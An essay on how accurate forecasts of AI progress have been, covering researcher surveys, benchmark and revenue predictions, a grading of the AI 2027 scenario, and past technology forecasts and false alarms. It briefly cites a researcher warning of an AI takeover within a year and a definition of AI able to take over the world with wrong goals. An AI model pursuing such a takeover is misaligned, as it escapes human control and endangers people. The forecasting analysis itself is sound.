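Muehlhauser undertook his study because he kept hearing that people had repeatedly overhyped AI, and that today's forecasts must therefore be too optimistic. He had expected to find several waves of overconfidence about human-level AI, but concluded that there was one big wave, which peaked between 1956 and 1973. Those early optimists were badly wrong. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems.

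### What makes a forecast good

A forecast that names a single year will nearly always be wrong, so it is fairer to test forecasts that give probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Testing this takes many forecasts, since one surprise may just be bad luck.

Good calibration is not enough by itself. John McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", which is hard to get wrong and no help to anyone making plans. Tournament organisers therefore use scores that also reward people for committing themselves. A common one is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

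(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident forecasts improve the average score only if they are right often enough.

Forecasts can be shown to be overconfident before anyone knows the answers. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true figure. One question was how AI would rank in a programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever rank the AI achieved. If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would be right. He saw the same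 overconfidence on every question, and he thinks it affects both people who say that AGI is coming and people who dismiss AI as a fad.

Much of the evidence below concerns superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. They earned that record mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, and forecasting AI has turned out to be different.

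### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Grace asked 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. After ChatGPT appeared, the writer Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that their median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six others, as you would expect from well-calibrated forecasts. They had expected AI to write the history essay in 2023, which he judged correct.

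Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had reached nine milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had done it in 2019. ChatGPT passed five milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

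Alexander suspects that many people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable. If "six years" is a polite way to say that a problem is hard but not hopeless, people will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. The answer may then look prescient in the first survey and foolish in the second, though people reached it the same way. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would mean people kept to the same date, and six years, which would mean they kept giving the same number of years.

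Even the 2016 forecasts look worse now than when they were graded. The researchers who answered in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022 all gave a median date of about 2060 for human-level AI. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release, the median was thirteen years earlier, at 2047. Individual researchers changed their forecasts more than these medians suggest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when people who had answered in 2016 were surveyed again in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

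The wording of the question changed survey answers more than any event did. In 2016, the median forecast was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for machines that could do so in every occupation. That is a gap of 77 years between two questions that Grace considered the same. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years.

### Forecasts of test scores

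A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. Benchmarks suit forecasting contests because everyone can see the score on the closing date.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked superforecasters at the company Hypermind to predict how well AI models would score on benchmarks one year later. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the best score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, was 44% at the time. The superforecasters predicted it would reach 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, they predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower than theirs.

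He did much better the next year. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his new forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. A calibrated forecaster usually gets results near the middle of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues add that the superforecasters were still too pessimistic that year. They want more scored questions about the next six to 24 months, to find out which kinds of forecaster deserve trust on longer-range questions.

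The largest test of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

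| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad question is treated as a simple yes or no, the superforecasters' median gets a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, both far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. The four misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same advance in language models caused all of them. Anyone who misjudged that advance in 2022 was bound to miss all four.

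The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue. The groups were not pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters came through social media or a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, which means they expected much faster progress than the public did.

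| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research, where 1 matches human experts | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

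Some of the starting scores were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% during the survey period, which made 40% easier to guess, though it was still a good forecast. The largest miss was on hacking. Some respondents explained that they had expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous.

Professional panels made larger errors on the same test. Benjamin Todd, who has long argued that AGI might come by 2030, joined an expert forecasting panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress than he did. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the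 end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread rising scores. If models improve at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so models can be improving quickly even while their scores are low.

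Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematical research. In December 2024 the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. An example was any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which a foundation offers a million dollars each. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd thought there was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the one about the equations that describe how fluids move.

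A forecasting question's terms can keep it open long after most people would call it settled. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026, the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The forecasters were partly predicting how quickly journals work. Todd says formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years.

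### Revenue, jobs and daily use

Forecasters who predicted AI test scores well were less accurate about revenue. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey listed an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the real one was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the miss. Tripling the correct figure would still give only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

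The next year's forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected with his median of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, the one forecast he thinks could prove too optimistic.

High revenue shows that customers find AI useful enough to pay for. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so it doesn't measure progress towards AGI. A company could earn hundreds of billions from software that writes code and still be far from building a machine that can do every human job.

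Some forecasts overestimated AI's effects outside the industry. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to call computers or technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. In May 2026 Altman, who had warned a year earlier that whole categories of jobs could vanish, said he was "delighted to be wrong", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. But most forecasters whom Todd reviewed had correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

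The political commentator Richard Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that those who predicted it would transform the world have not been right so far. Someone who has forecast AI's test scores very accurately has therefore shown skill at only the first kind of forecast.

In the survey that Epoch AI examined, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting 2025's results than people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on every test score for the next three years and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what matters. Similarly, the 2022 tournament's organisers found no correlation between how accurate people were on the settled questions and how likely they thought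 it was that AI or anything else would cause human extinction.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with many figures that readers can check, and its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". The figures make it unusually easy to grade, and two members of the team graded it in February 2026.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. If a figure doubles in one year in the scenario but takes eighteen months in reality, the pace is about 67%. They estimated the overall pace at roughly 65%, then raised this to about 75% in July 2026, when they had more data.

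| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd, who also judges that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario and ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario predicted that in 2025 AI assistants for everyday tasks would struggle to find users while coding agents would begin to change programmers' work, which is roughly what happened.

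The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories of prediction and then across them, whereas counting each prediction separately would have given 75% or 84%. They were grading their own forecasts, so it is reassuring that they chose the method that gave the lowest figure. They also found an error in their published graph of how long a task AI can complete. Progress was on schedule against the curve they had meant to publish, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, but was 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published curve.

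All these grades concern the early part of the scenario, which mostly continued existing trends. The scenario's dramatic claim is that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and greatly accelerate progress. A good grade for 2025 is weak evidence for that claim, because nobody had yet seen AI drive its own development in this way.

By early 2026 the *AI 2027* team expected AI to progress more slowly than in their scenario, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gave their new range for AGI as 2029 to 2032. In November METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They now think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027.

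It is reasonable for forecasters to revise their timelines in both directions, because a forecaster who could foresee that the next revision would be later should make that revision now. The size of the jump is more worrying. In August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either something very unlikely happened or the model was overconfident, and the team is looking for the fault in the model.

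The new forecast also relies heavily on one company. The team's several methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but most start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and OpenAI's data show much less acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi finds the direction of the update sensible but fears some people are overreacting.

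### Dates announced in public

Forecasting contests record every participant's answer to a fixed question. Dates that company leaders announce in interviews are not collected this way, and people tend to remember the boldest ones.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five, of which one had come true, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were:

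- Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The score of one in five is partly a result of the site choosing loud predictions, which tend to be extreme. Several of the misses were also partly right. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) says he "failed utterly". Yet in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. That was probably too high, since Anthropic put the figure at more than 80% in June. Amodei's prediction was wrong for programmers in general but nearly right for Anthropic's, though somewhat early.

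Graders can be unfair to people who state probabilities. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false, although a single miss is only weak evidence against a 60% forecast.

Todd's comparison of the two kinds of forecast covers about eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public expected too little progress from AI, experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that anything a leader promises in six months will take six to eighteen months. The rule fits Amodei's claim about code, at least inside Anthropic. It fits Altman's fear for jobs less well, and it does not help with Musk's claim because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is smarter than every human.

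Sceptics make public predictions too. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make breakthroughs in mathematics, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt's prediction came true within about fourteen months. A fair record of forecasts would include predictions that AI could not do something, with the same deadlines.

### The dates people give now

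As of the end of 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from a few months to many decades away, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

| Who | When they said it | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", roughly as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the best human team without AI | Probably in 2027 |
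| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Less than 50% in 2027, but not by much |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI able to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, which doubles the pace of science | Even odds by 2038 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
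| Superforecasters | 2022 | One system that passes a long Turing test, answers expert questions, solves programming problems and learns a difficult video game | Median of 2060 |

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano forecast a different event, an AI takeover. According to thezvi, he said in November 2026 that this might happen within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Someone who expected AGI next year but thought its makers could control it would disagree with him.

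The superforecasters' date is the oldest in the table, and their answers conflict. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy just as profoundly. The later date should have had the higher chance, unless they thought Bostrom's standard for AGI would be far easier to meet than the survey's definition.

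The tournament's forecasters also had less reason to be accurate about distant dates. Nobody can score a forecast for 2060 until then, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they shared evidence or because they wanted to match the group, and the results don't show which.

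The forecasts that use strict definitions can be checked at very different times. Anthropic's window ends within months, while the tournament's question about Bostrom ends in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would declare by then that AGI exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%.

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues may be harder to grade, although its date is near. A company with excellent human researchers and excellent AI ones can use both, so outsiders would have to judge from its hiring, pay and speed of progress whether it could do without the humans.

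## What do past forecasts and alarms about other technologies show?

Most AGI forecasts have not yet reached their target dates, but people have been making predictions about other technologies for well over a century, and researchers have checked how often those predictions were right. Their estimates range from 14% to 89%. Much of that variation comes from how they chose the predictions and what they counted as a success.

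### Scoring old predictions

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each prediction on a five-point scale. About 45% had an average rating good enough to count as correct. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

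A score of 45% is not bad for guesses made 33 years ahead, but Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably did not mean something weaker. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 were even more likely.

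Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise hardly improved accuracy, and predictions of continuity were right about as often as predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself. Recent AI forecasters have had similar trouble predicting AI's effects on revenue and public opinion.

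These studies mostly covered whether a predicted event happened, but *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also measured whether it happened on time. A forecast could be early or late by up to 30% of its length, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the nine characteristics examined, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast clearly affected accuracy. Methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. If that holds for AI, an expert's opinion that AGI is possible deserves more trust than the expert's predicted date for it.

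Fye and colleagues studied about 300 forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the same research group later checked 1,055 and again found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But a study of longer forecasts commissioned by Muehlhauser, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), found no advantage for shorter horizons. Success rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Many of these forecasts were about population, energy or the economy.

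The highest scores come from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether the predicted technologies existed.

| Study | What it scored | What counted as right | Share right |
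|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 predictions from 1967 for the year 2000 | A good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more on many subjects | The same, or within the range the forecaster gave | 35% |
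| Kott and Perconti | 81 military predictions for 2020 | A working system existed anywhere in the world, with credit for partial success | 76% |

### Why the hit rates differ

If someone predicted in 1990 that armies would have a certain weapon in 2020, and they had it by 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the weapon existed by the stated year. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their rule required this thirty-year forecast to come true between 2011 and 2029. The looser standard is enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether the weapon will be available by 2020, but not for someone deciding whether to act now or wait, because a fifteen-year error can reverse that decision.

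Kott and Perconti also scored the predictions by two looser standards. They found that 81% were at least half true, and 89% named a field where research had advanced and was still active. Predictions of fusion power would meet the second standard, even though no fusion plant yet supplies electricity.

The choice of predictions matters as much as the scoring. Kott and Perconti removed statements too vague to judge. They also deleted qualifications, changing "it is possible, if research succeeds" to "it will", which was unfair to cautious forecasters. Their list includes a prediction that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that laser weapons would not be available, so one was likely to be right either way. Both men worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which plans research decades ahead and so has an interest in such forecasts looking reliable.

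Mullins could verify 57% of the forecasts that seemed clear enough to check, and nobody knows whether the rest were more or less accurate. She reports that forecasts from expert panels succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 48% for forecasts based on numerical trends. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, whose poor results could explain much of the difference.

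Forecast accuracy also varies by field. Albright's judges thought that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. AI has similar trends in computing power and test scores, but no one has identified the point on them that corresponds to AGI, so the good record of computing forecasts does not easily carry over to forecasts of AGI.

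None of these studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti regard this as the most serious limitation, since failing to foresee a new weapon may harm an army as much as preparing for one that never appears.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed research on past long-range forecasts and concluded that it is hard to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong. The 1964 RAND report expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would qualify. People who forecast AGI still have this problem. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and most had little reason to expect that anyone would check their accuracy.

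He adds that a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can correctly predict that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. A fair test compares the forecast with a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, but the old studies seldom include one. Muehlhauser found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems. Neither the 14% nor the 76% in the table is therefore a reliable estimate of the chance that a forecast of AGI is right.

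### The hype cycle

Some people think they can predict what will happen to a technology by placing it on a standard curve. The best-known curve is the "hype cycle", which the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes how expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations" and collapse into a "trough of disillusionment". They then rise slowly up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", when the technology comes into ordinary use. The curve tracks what people expect of a technology and doesn't directly measure what the technology can do.

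Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the evidence did not match the company's reports. If most technologies did follow the cycle, an investor who saw great excitement about AI could wait for the slump and buy then, knowing that a recovery would follow. Dedehayir and Steinert still think that hype exists, but they suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop and spread, which may make Gartner's curve unnecessary.

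Shi and Herniman, however, describe a study of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. They also note that academic research has done little more than check whether the pattern occurs, and that researchers have measured it differently, using patents, press coverage or online searches.

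The weak point of the hype cycle is its claim that a technology recovers and reaches a plateau after the excitement fades. Excitement that rises and then falls is common, and expecting it takes no special model. The claim of a recovery goes much further, and it is hard to refute because a technology that has stayed in the trough for twenty years could still climb out the next year. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, a believer in the cycle could have announced that AI had passed its peak, but could not have used the curve to tell whether the next models would be better.

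### Four alarms

Counting correct forecasts checks only whether and when something happened, but an alarm can also be wrong about what is at stake, how much time is left to act, or what should be done. Fusion power, the missile gap, the atomic bomb and the year 2000 problem are too few and too different to give a success rate, but they show which of these claims turned out to be wrong.

Fusion power, which would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, has repeatedly missed its forecast dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1976 American planners projected a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, and warned that flat spending might never produce one. The government later spent even less than the flat budget, so the forecast was never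 properly tested. But lack of money doesn't explain every delay. ITER, a huge experimental reactor that seven partners agreed to build in France in 2006, was due to start running in about 2016, and its managers now expect to begin research in 2034. The stakes were real, because cheap fusion would supply enormous amounts of clean energy. The claim that time was running out was much weaker, since a reactor that arrives thirty years late is still worth having. The money spent on fusion has produced slow progress. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the equipment drew roughly a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction released.

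The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 of these missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961 the agencies put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The stakes were as high as claimed, because a surprise attack that destroyed America's bombers on the ground could have left it unable to strike back, but the threat was urgent only if the Soviet missiles were real. Building more American missiles would have been a sensible response to a real gap. Since there was no gap, the buildup gave the United States a large lead, which some historians think encouraged the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba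 in 1962. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap from spy plane photographs, but he kept them secret, so voters had to judge the alarm without the best evidence.

The atomic warning of 1939 correctly predicted the weapon but was mistaken about the race with Germany to build it. In August that year Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by Leo Szilard. It said that scientists would almost certainly achieve a nuclear chain reaction "in the immediate future" and that very powerful bombs might follow. A team in Chicago achieved the reaction in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. If anything, the letter understated the danger, since it supposed that a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane. The urgency came from the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. But the German army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942,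 and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Szilard could not have known that in 1939, so his fear was reasonable. He proposed only official contact with physicists, a supply of uranium and help in finding money. The programme that eventually followed produced the bomb, but it continued after Allied investigators had learned that Germany had none. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

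The year 2000 problem had a real deadline that everybody knew. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 unless they were repaired before New Year's Day. Predictions of the damage ranged from a brief nuisance to a world recession. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and little went wrong. One British computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and an American system for handling spy-satellite data broke down for several hours. Many engineers say that the repairs averted something much worse. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin reply that countries that spent far less came through about as well. This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but not that all of it was, because countries that did little may have relied less on old software,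 and they also benefited from corrections that foreign suppliers had already made.

In the missile gap, the 1939 warning and the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, the urgency came from a rival whose progress outsiders could not see and overestimated. American intelligence made the opposite mistake when it judged that the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1953. The test came in 1949. Claims that China is about to win the AI race, or that it is years behind, therefore need evidence of what Chinese laboratories are doing.

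In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Cole Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion, says that promises of superintelligence resemble those he has heard in his own field. He complains that promoters treat utopia as "just one round of investment away" and that money flows to quick successes instead of hard engineering. He thinks fusion, unlike superintelligence, has a measurable goal, and he worries that governments will have cut education and climate research for the sake of AI before anyone can tell that the deadline has passed. This is a fair warning about haste, but the comparison with fusion was a poor guide to AI progress. Donovan called AI models "bad at math" in December 2025, and within a year they had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

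### What a false alarm proves

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, through bombing, nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, resource exhaustion and global warming. In 1932, for example, the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The war came seven years later and bombers burned whole cities, but civilisation survived. The article says that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning, but that the number of them suggests a common cause that has little to do with the evidence.

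That may be partly true, but some entries on the list are there because people acted. Wealthy countries forced industry to clean up its smoke and waste in the 1970s, and governments later agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Palladium presents these as problems that industry proved able to solve, but they are also cases where warnings led governments to act. The list of disasters that never happened therefore includes useful alarms as well as foolish ones.

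A cruder version of the argument is to mock a single old fear, and coffee is a favourite example. In 1675 Charles II of England ordered coffee houses to close because he thought people spread false and seditious stories there, but he withdrew the order within two weeks. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander responded to a comparison between the fear of coffee and the fear of AI. He found the reasoning baffling, because one fear that came to nothing cannot show that a different fear will too. People can also cite past fears that came true.

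Reassurances have also been wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Past false alarms are no more reason to dismiss every alarm than his error is to dismiss every reassurance. A fair record would include both alarms and reassurances, as it would for forecasts of AI. Wise's study is the closest to such a record for technology in general, and in it predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change.

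A list of failed dates has another flaw when the predicted event has never happened. Every prediction whose date has passed is then false, whether the event is one year away or a thousand. At the end of 1996, every expired prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match had failed, including Simon's, but Deep Blue did it the following May. A record of human extinction predictions can never include a success, because nobody would survive to record it.

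When a predicted date passes without the event, people should be less sure that the event will ever happen, but they may have more reason than before to prepare for it in the following decades. Suppose that in 2000 someone gave a 25% chance that an event would happen by 2025, 25% that it would happen between 2025 and 2050, and 50% that it would happen later or never. If 2025 passes without the event, the first 25% drops out and the other two probabilities have to be scaled up to total 100%. The chance that the event happens by 2050 falls from 50% to 33%, but the chance that it happens between 2025 and 2050 rises from 25% to 33%.

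Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an alarm should move a listener:

chance the danger is real, given an alarm = (prior × alarm rate if real) ÷ (prior × alarm rate if real + (1 − prior) × alarm rate if not real)

The prior is the chance the listener gave before hearing the alarm. Suppose it is 5%, and that people raise an alarm in 90% of cases where the danger is real and in 30% of cases where it is not. The rule gives 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%. It may be easier to picture 1,000 possible dangers, of which 50 are real:

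| How people raise alarms | Alarms about real dangers | Alarms about unreal dangers | Chance that a given alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 90% of real cases and 30% of unreal ones | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| In 90% of real cases and 60% of unreal ones | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| Always | 50 | 950 | 5% |

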